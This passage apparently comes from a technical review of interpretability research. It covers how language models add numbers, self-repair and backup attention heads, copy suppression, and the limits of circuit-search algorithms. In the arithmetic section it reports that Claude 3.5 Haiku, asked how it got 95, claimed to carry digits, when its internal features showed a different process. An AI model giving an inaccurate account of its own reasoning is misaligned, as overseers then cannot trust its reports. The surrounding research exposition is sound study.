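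These experiments show that the neurons matter on the prompts where their rules apply, but not whether the rules are separate pieces of memorised knowledge or parts of one procedure. The number of matching rules doesn't predict success either. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and found more matching neurons, on average, for the prompts it got wrong. On those prompts, though, the matching neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit.

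### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the residual stream after the first layer varied periodically with the number, most clearly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. One component also rose roughly in a straight line. They therefore modelled the stream at the token for a number a as

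h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

where C is a matrix fitted to the data. Each cosine and sine pair places a on a circle, which it goes around once every T numbers. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

To test the helix fit, they patched the fitted value into a run on a different sum and compared the effect with that of patching in the real value. In GPT-J, the real value raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. The helix fit raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much, and a polynomial fit by up to 3.09.

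Numbers represented as points on a circle can be added by adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small models. For 36 + 59, it works as follows.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What the angle implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
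| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

The largest circle would be enough if the model could read it precisely, but 94, 95 and 96 lie only 3.6° apart on it. The small circles separate these neighbours. Suppose a model scored each candidate n by adding up cos(2π(n − 95)/T) over the four circles. Then 95 would score 4, while 94 and 96 would score about 1.1. But 85 would score 3.8, so the circles fix the last digit much more securely than the size of the number. 195 would also score 4, and the model would need the straight line to rule it out.

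In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later blocks turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model could complete 80% of the prompts when they kept 1% of the neurons and mean-ablated the rest. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helix formula preserved about 75% of that performance.

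A more serious gap than the missing quarter is that the experiments could not isolate how the blocks combine two helices into a third, which is the step that performs the addition. The helix of the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. The paper acknowledges that a model may use the Clock algorithm together with other methods.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers used features instead of neurons because they expected features to be easier to interpret. Features are the units of a trained substitute for the model's MLP blocks.

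One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 9. This activates a feature for adding a final 6 and a final 9, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The estimate of 92 is a little too low, but the nearest number ending in 5 is 95.

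Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, tested the paths by reversing the sign of selected features. Reversing the feature for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features on either operand disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the paths are largely separate, at least on this prompt. The exact digits are harder to interpret, because 98 suggests that the model added 9 and 9, yet reversing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, where 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

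Ameisen and colleagues call the features for combinations such as 6 and 9 a lookup table, and explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. If the two operands contribute separately, the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must together equal the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must then also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't use the operands directly to fire only when the sum is 5. The argument doesn't apply to Llama models, whose neurons multiply two such totals together, so Llama may be able to add in fewer steps.

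When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The features active on that prompt were the same as before, so the explanation was wrong.

As in factual recall, a logit difference can hide one of the mechanisms. Comparing 95 with 85 would miss most of the last-digit path because both numbers end in 5, and comparing 95 with 96 would miss most of the size path because the numbers are so close.

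### One computation or several

Nikankin and colleagues found rules where Kantamneni and Tegmark found circles, even though both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The teams asked different questions. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by the prompts on which they fire, while Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the information that the neurons read and write. The two accounts can describe the same neurons, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing views.

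The best evidence for this comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). The paper locates the addition step of Llama 3.1 8B in the MLP block of layer 18, and identifies 28 neurons there whose outputs lie largely in the part of the residual stream that carries the sum. Each neuron fires periodically as the sum increases, and writes to a circle with the same period. Two of them write to the circle of period 2. One fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other only when two even numbers make an even sum. Nikankin and colleagues would call these heuristics. On the larger circles, several neurons each contribute a vector, and these add up to a vector that points to the right answer, so a set of partial rules can together carry out a rotation.

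Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing the rest of that block left accuracy at 86%, but every other layer was still running, so this figure does not measure the 28 neurons' share of the computation. Feucht and colleagues also had to amplify the circles to ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company behind the study, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

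Features and neurons also overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched three publicly available sets of features and found features that closely matched the 28 neurons. Removing these features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had a strong effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* searched the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that track the last digit of the sum, as Anthropic's features do. It found at least one good match for each of the ten digits, all above layer 18. Their position in the later layers would fit a model that first adds on circles and then reads off the digit. The search also found a neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, but none for remainders after division by 3 or 7, as one would expect if the periods come from the decimal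 system.

The three accounts of the last digit probably describe one kind of computation at different levels. The evidence comes mainly from Llama, and nobody outside Anthropic can run the same comparison on Claude. Models can also differ in how they add. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the way numbers were split into tokens determined whether circles formed. When each number was a single token, the models could use several strategies, and their representations varied with the training algorithm.

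The accounts agree less about how models represent the size of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues attribute it to neurons for ranges of results, Kantamneni and Tegmark to a large circle and a line, and Anthropic's researchers to rough estimates. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, instead found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and could change a chosen digit of the model's answer. In Llama, the neurons that seem to track the tens digit are noisier than those for the last digit, and may respond to the approximate sum instead. Ameisen and colleagues also point to features in Claude for sums that start with 9 or 95, which have no simple description in terms of circles.

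Feucht and colleagues probably missed part of this mechanism too. When they kept only their 28 neurons in the block, most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers, and they suspect that their threshold excluded neurons with long periods. In another experiment, they copied the internal sum from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. Llama often answered 14, but sometimes 114, which lies at the same point as 14 on every circle they studied.

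Researchers still disagree about whether to call the whole process an algorithm. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) keeps the "bag of heuristics" description, while *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) credits Llama with a "truly general and reliable algorithm". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in one model. The evidence suggests that Llama reuses a mechanism for months, weekdays and hours as well as plain sums. It is too early to call that mechanism truly general, because Feucht and colleagues tested plain addition only on numbers up to 100.

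## Components that take over when others are removed

Ablation reliably measures a component's importance only if the rest of the model behaves as before. In many language models, however, later components change their output when an earlier one is removed and restore part of its contribution, which researchers call self-repair. Ablation can then make an important component look minor. It can also miss the components that compensate, because removing them changes little while the original is still working.

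### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The first known case is the backup name movers of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found that these eight heads had the most direct influence on the answer once the three name movers were removed. In the intact model, four of them behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

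*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. On the paper's prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run then lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response causes part of the recovery. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

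Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone, so no score based on these measurements can separate them. They therefore ablate each head with and without the name movers present, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. This ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, which is worse than chance. The method therefore finds substitutes for a particular set of heads, which the researcher has to know first.

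### Direct effect, total effect and compensation

Self-repair makes two measures of a component's importance differ: its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect, which direct logit attribution estimates, is what the component's own output adds to a logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the right answer's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The table shows one way this could happen, with invented figures for the other components.

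| Source of the right answer's logit | Intact run | Head ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| A later head | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| A late MLP block | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Everything else | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 3.40 | 3.20 | −0.20 |

The later head and the MLP block restore equal amounts of the answer's logit, but only the head does more of what the removed component did. The MLP block was lowering the logit before the removal and now lowers it less.

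McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both responses in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, replacing it with values from 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation also removes input to later components.

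In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute substantially more, while other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP blocks often lower the logit of the top-ranked token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. The attention response mattered more after early ablations, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

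### Self-repair on ordinary text

Because factual prompts are a narrow sample and a whole attention layer is a large component to remove, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on text from The Pile, the data set used to train the Pythia models. They found self-repair after ablating many of the later heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model made up for almost none of the head's lost effect, and on others it did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

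One contributor is LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the model computes its logits. It divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head tends to shorten the stream and reduce the factor to a new value, S′. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

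Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head loses a direct effect of 0.5. The change is then 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling alone has made up 0.19 of the 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though elsewhere they describe this as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The figure is rough because they used only the tokens on which each head mattered most and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, LayerNorm's scaling factor fell on 91% of these tokens when they ablated the head using values from other text, and on all of them when they used zeros.

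Another contributor to self-repair is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron that depends on the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that responded most compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, the neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a study of one prompt format would probably miss most of the neurons involved.

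Rushing and Nanda think that circuit studies can still work despite much of this. A study only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they should stand out even after partial repair. Their argument is reasonable for averages over ordinary text, but repair can be complete on a narrow set of prompts, which is what circuit studies usually use. The argument also doesn't help with finding dormant backups.

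### Copy suppression

The IOI circuit also has two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found that it has a more general role. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes the correct next word, "war", more likely.

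To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else that it does. They kept its response only to the earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of each response that lowered the logit of the token itself. They then compared the stripped-down head with complete removal of the head's direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − D(stripped) / D(removed)

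D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values. The result was 76.9%. This is an unusually thorough account of a single component, though it doesn't explain precisely when the head acts or how strongly.

Copy suppression also explains why head 10.7 looks harmful on IOI. The name movers promote "Mary", a name already in the text, and head 10.7 lowers its logit. The copied name is always the right answer in the templates, so they never include cases where suppressing a copy helps. When the name movers are removed, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the logit difference partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI to heads 10.7 and 11.10.

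When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. It is still unclear what the backup heads detect. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the signal reaching these heads that directly represents "Mary" in the output, most of the backup heads hardly changed.

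### How suppression develops in training

A study of a finished model can also miss mechanisms that shaped its behaviour earlier. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed IOI through the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early on, all three came to prefer the repeated name, "John". At step 2,000 the smallest model chose the right name only 32% of the time, although its general next-word prediction was still improving.

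Part of the cause was a set of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference in every model. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name at the position these heads read, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which is good evidence that they were copying.

The head that most helps suppress "John" in the finished 160-million-parameter model was almost inactive at step 2,000, when it placed 0.9% of its attention on the second "John". That share rose to 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin then put the head's final parameters into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, which closed 35% of the gap to the finished model. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in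 the 1-billion-parameter model.

This head lowers the model's score for the wrong name, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score for the right one. Both could be suppressing whatever earlier heads copy, but the transplant does not test that. Copying comes before suppression, which fits one of McDougall and colleagues' theories, that suppression develops to correct crude copying. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to know why copying comes first.

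### Why self-repair happens

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates for removed components, so dropout isn't necessary, although it may contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that training may occasionally break a component by accident and reward models that still work without it, but they call this conjecture.

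Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, in which successive layers refine a running guess at the next token. On this view, several heads can do the same job. The first to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done, and if that head is removed, a later one does the job instead. As evidence, they found that backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. The backup heads also began copying names on the indirect object identification (IOI) task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, feeding one head's output back into its own input reduced its contribution, as expected if the output carries a "done" signal.

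Some jobs don't seem to have such substitutes, which is evidence against the iterative inference hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, and the S-inhibition heads are part of a chain of steps that later layers could not easily repeat. Iterative inference may therefore explain the backup name movers without explaining self-repair in general.

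A more recent proposal denies that components switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. Instead of deleting them, the researchers varied their signal λ from its normal value (1), through a neutral midpoint (0), to the value from the opposite statement (−1). They measured the contribution E of each later unit, such as a neuron, and fitted a straight line:

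E(λ) = own + γλ

If own is 0.1 and γ is −0.3, the unit lowers the model's preference for the right verdict by 0.2 in a normal run and raises it by 0.1 at the midpoint. The same rule applies throughout, so nothing has switched on. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fitted a line with a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

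The lines are good evidence that these components respond gradually, but weaker evidence that all repair comes from components reducing their opposition. A head that helps a little in a normal run and more as the signal fades would also produce a negative slope, and the backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured fit that description. Ahmad and colleagues chose units based on whether the units promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

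Ablation itself may also produce some of the repair. Replacing a component's output can put the model into an internal state that no text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be an uninteresting result of this. The LayerNorm effect is the clearest example. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm factor fixed. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backup heads on IOI kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling explains little of that growth.

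In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of repair contributes on IOI. When they removed the ten strongest name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits of the loss. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this and other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for LayerNorm, so no single kind of repair explains the whole recovery on this task.

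Pythia models of different sizes recovered by different amounts after losing heads with the same combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the full 0.5 logits and ended slightly above its normal score, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that the smaller model has more copy suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2. If this holds for other tasks, ablation understates components' effects most in the small models that circuit researchers usually study.

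The larger, 12-billion-parameter model still has backup attention heads. In a second experiment with somewhat greater damage, its remaining heads restored a net 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 of the responding heads from adjusting, the loss grew by 0.30. They suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel in the net figure, but they have not tested this.

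## Why search algorithms miss parallel paths

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through a long series of patching experiments. Algorithms can now do much of this search. Most of them search over edges, the connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later component. Because every component reads from the residual stream, it has an edge from every component in earlier layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A search keeps a small share of these edges and fills the others with values from a corrupted prompt. Most of these algorithms rely on noising, so when two paths do the same job, they tend to keep only one or neither.

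### Three ways to search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, a greedy pruning algorithm. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, swaps in the value from a corrupted prompt, and measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the pruned model's. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently, so every later test runs with that edge already corrupted.

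One of ACDC's test tasks was Greater-Than, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had already found. On indirect object identification (IOI), ACDC missed the negative name movers when it scored edges by logit difference. When it used KL divergence instead, it recovered them only at very low thresholds.

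Testing edges one by one is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the loss L (here, a penalty for poor performance on the task) changes when an internal value changes slightly. The score of an edge from component u to component v is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ is u's output on the normal prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. This takes two forward runs and one backward pass, after which the researcher keeps the top-scoring edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP recovered known circuits better on average than the earlier methods, including ACDC.

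EAP assumes that the slope at the normal prompt holds all the way to the corrupted one. If a neuron is already fully active, its slope can be close to zero even when the answer depends on it, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) warns that EAP can then miss key intermediate components. EAP-IG, introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts (five in that paper). On prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", which need a plural verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG avoided this problem. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching passed 0.8.

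The remaining approach is to learn which edges to keep. In Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, each edge has a mask z between 0 and 1, and the receiving component reads

z × normal value + (1 − z) × corrupted value

Training keeps the model's own parameters fixed and adjusts all the masks together, to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing most masks towards 0. A final step rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on IOI prompts from 30 templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small. A lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit.

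| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. It found circuits of 1,041 and 1,464 edges that came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions. But all these scores measure faithfulness, and a circuit can be faithful without being complete.

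### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain the gap by how a component combines its inputs. At an AND gate, the component has its effect only if all the inputs are present, while at an OR gate any one is enough. At an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately, as in the earlier example of a model that tests for divisibility by 6.

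They built each gate in a toy transformer in which two attention heads, A and B, feed one MLP block. Each head outputs 0 when corrupted and 1 normally, except that B's normal output is 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The block computes ReLU(A + B − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) for OR and ReLU(A + B) for ADDER, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The table gives the block's output.

| Gate | Both normal | Noise A | Noise B | Both corrupted | Denoise A | Denoise B |
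|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The effect of noising is the change from the "both normal" column, and the effect of denoising is the change from the "both corrupted" column. The AND and OR rows show that noising misses both inputs of an OR gate and denoising misses both inputs of an AND gate, as Heimersheim and Nanda had already described. Chen and colleagues add the ADDER gate, whose inputs both methods detect, and work out how each family of algorithms handles all three gates.

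On the OR gate, ACDC tests A first and removes it because the output doesn't change. Removing B would now lower the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. Conmy and colleagues reported this failure in their ACDC paper, using a similar toy model. Edge Pruning also keeps only one input, because a second would add an edge without bringing the output any closer to the full model's. Which input it keeps depends on the starting values of the masks.

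EAP finds neither input because both gradients are zero. In the normal run A + B is 2, and the output doesn't change until the sum falls below 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to gradient-based estimates, but the second derivative is also zero at this point, so a correction calculated only there would not help.

Chen and colleagues did not test EAP-IG, which should do better on this gate. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input scores about 0.5 and the method finds both. The same calculation works for the AND gate. In a real model, blending two prompts may not move the heads' outputs in a straight line, so the calculation doesn't show that EAP-IG finds parallel paths there, but it is a reason to test it.

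### The smallest faithful circuit

ACDC and Edge Pruning aim for small, faithful circuits, so they would miss parallel paths even with a better search. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. In the toy OR gate, a circuit with A alone outputs 1, as the full model does, so adding B makes the circuit larger but no more faithful.

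They measure completeness in the weaker sense described earlier, by removing the circuit from the model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. If the circuit has only A, the model still has B and its output stays at 1, so the circuit fails. The smallest circuit that passes must contain every edge of the OR and ADDER gates, but only one edge of each AND gate, because losing one input disables the gate. Optimising for either property alone can therefore leave out part of the mechanism. It can also allow many equally good answers. A model with ten two-input OR gates, for example, has 1,024 smallest faithful circuits, which helps explain why repeated runs can return different ones.

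Circuits found in GPT-2 small show signs of such omissions. Bhaskar and colleagues removed edges one at a time from circuits found by Edge Pruning and from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges with no effect on the model had a small effect on the circuit. This would happen if the model had a backup path that the circuit lacked, as the researchers suggest.

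### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues address this by running each search in both directions. For ACDC, they add the effects of noising and denoising before applying the threshold. For EAP, they add the gradient scores from the normal and corrupted runs, and for Edge Pruning, they train two sets of masks and average them. This roughly doubles the computation for a search, but still takes much less than testing combinations of edges.

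By comparing the two searches, they also sort the edges into three types. Edges found only by noising are labelled AND, edges found only by denoising are labelled OR, and edges found by both are labelled ADDER. To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing a second AND edge made little further difference, removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The check is partly circular, because edges are labelled OR partly for having little effect under noising.

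On IOI, the gates fit what researchers knew about the heads. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. For example, induction heads needed input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers formed an ADDER gate at the output.

To measure completeness, Chen and colleagues compared combined circuits with noising-only circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task. Removing the combined circuits from GPT-2 small did noticeably more damage, measured by both KL divergence and accuracy. The gain was largest for EAP, as the toy model predicts. They present these results as graphs and give no average gain. Faithfulness improved clearly for EAP but hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning,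 so a researcher using either of those two methods who looked only at faithfulness would see no reason to use the combined method.

The number of gates of each type found in GPT-2 small depended on the search algorithm. ACDC's combined circuits had nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP found far fewer OR edges, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges and few of the other two types. The proportions therefore reflect the algorithm more than the model, although ADDER gates contributed the most to the output with every method.

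The sorting assumes that the two searches are equally strict. If noising keeps many more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be mistaken for AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges. They compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found the estimated error acceptable when the sizes were close. But if the two circuits are exactly the same size, the number of edges found only in one equals the number found only in the other, so the sorting will produce as many AND edges as OR edges whatever the model is like.

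The analysis also treats each gate as if it fed the output directly. Suppose A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, and that this gate and another component, B, feed an OR gate. Noising A₁ switches off the AND gate, but B keeps the output on. Denoising A₁ doesn't change the output either, because A₂ is still corrupted. An algorithm that tests each edge separately would miss A₁ and A₂ whether it used noising or denoising, even though together they are enough to produce the answer.

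### Dormant backups

Denoising also has trouble with paths that are inactive in a normal run. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains how this case differs from an OR gate, using an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together, neither throw was necessary, as with an OR gate. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller counts backup heads as an example.

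Ablation misses such backups while the active component is still working. Denoising misses them too, because it copies the backup's dormant value from the normal run, and putting that value into a corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour.

Mueller suggests also forcing high activations into components that are normally inactive. This could reveal a backup before anyone knows what it backs up, but an artificial value may produce effects the component never has on real text.

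In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the other case, two active components that are each sufficient, in a large language model. Redundant components usually add to one another's effects, which makes each of them detectable. The OR edges in GPT-2 small are some evidence that this case occurs, but a weak ADDER edge can look like an OR edge if its effect under noising falls just below the threshold. Mueller still objects to treating a few missed components as acceptable, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search would then consistently miss those kinds.

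### Causes that don't reach the output

A search can miss part of a mechanism even when there is no parallel path. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Each step depends on the one before, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, so this kind of dependence is not transitive.

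In a neural network, a component can strongly affect an intermediate result that matters to the answer, yet barely affect the answer itself. A search that keeps only components that change the output will miss it. Mueller found an example in a *Sparse Feature Circuits* circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The circuit was made of features, which a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next number, but the circuit included no inputs to that feature, so it did not explain how the model recognised a list.

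Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of the logit difference. The new circuit had features for individual numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. It also had features for citation markers, because many of the prompts contained citations. Keeping every such dependency would soon make a circuit too large to understand. Mueller recommends keeping some of them and using more varied prompts to filter out those that matter only on a few inputs.

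### Why not test every combination?

Testing sets of edges together would expose many of these missing paths, but there are too many sets to test. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges. At the average speed of the five-hour ACDC run above, testing each pair once would take about ten years, and some backups would show up only in tests that remove three or more edges.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied multilayer perceptrons, treating single neurons as the units. They proved that it is NP-complete to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's output on one input. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer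 scientists doubt that one exists. The same holds for finding a small set of neurons whose removal, or replacement with values from another input, changes the output in the required way.

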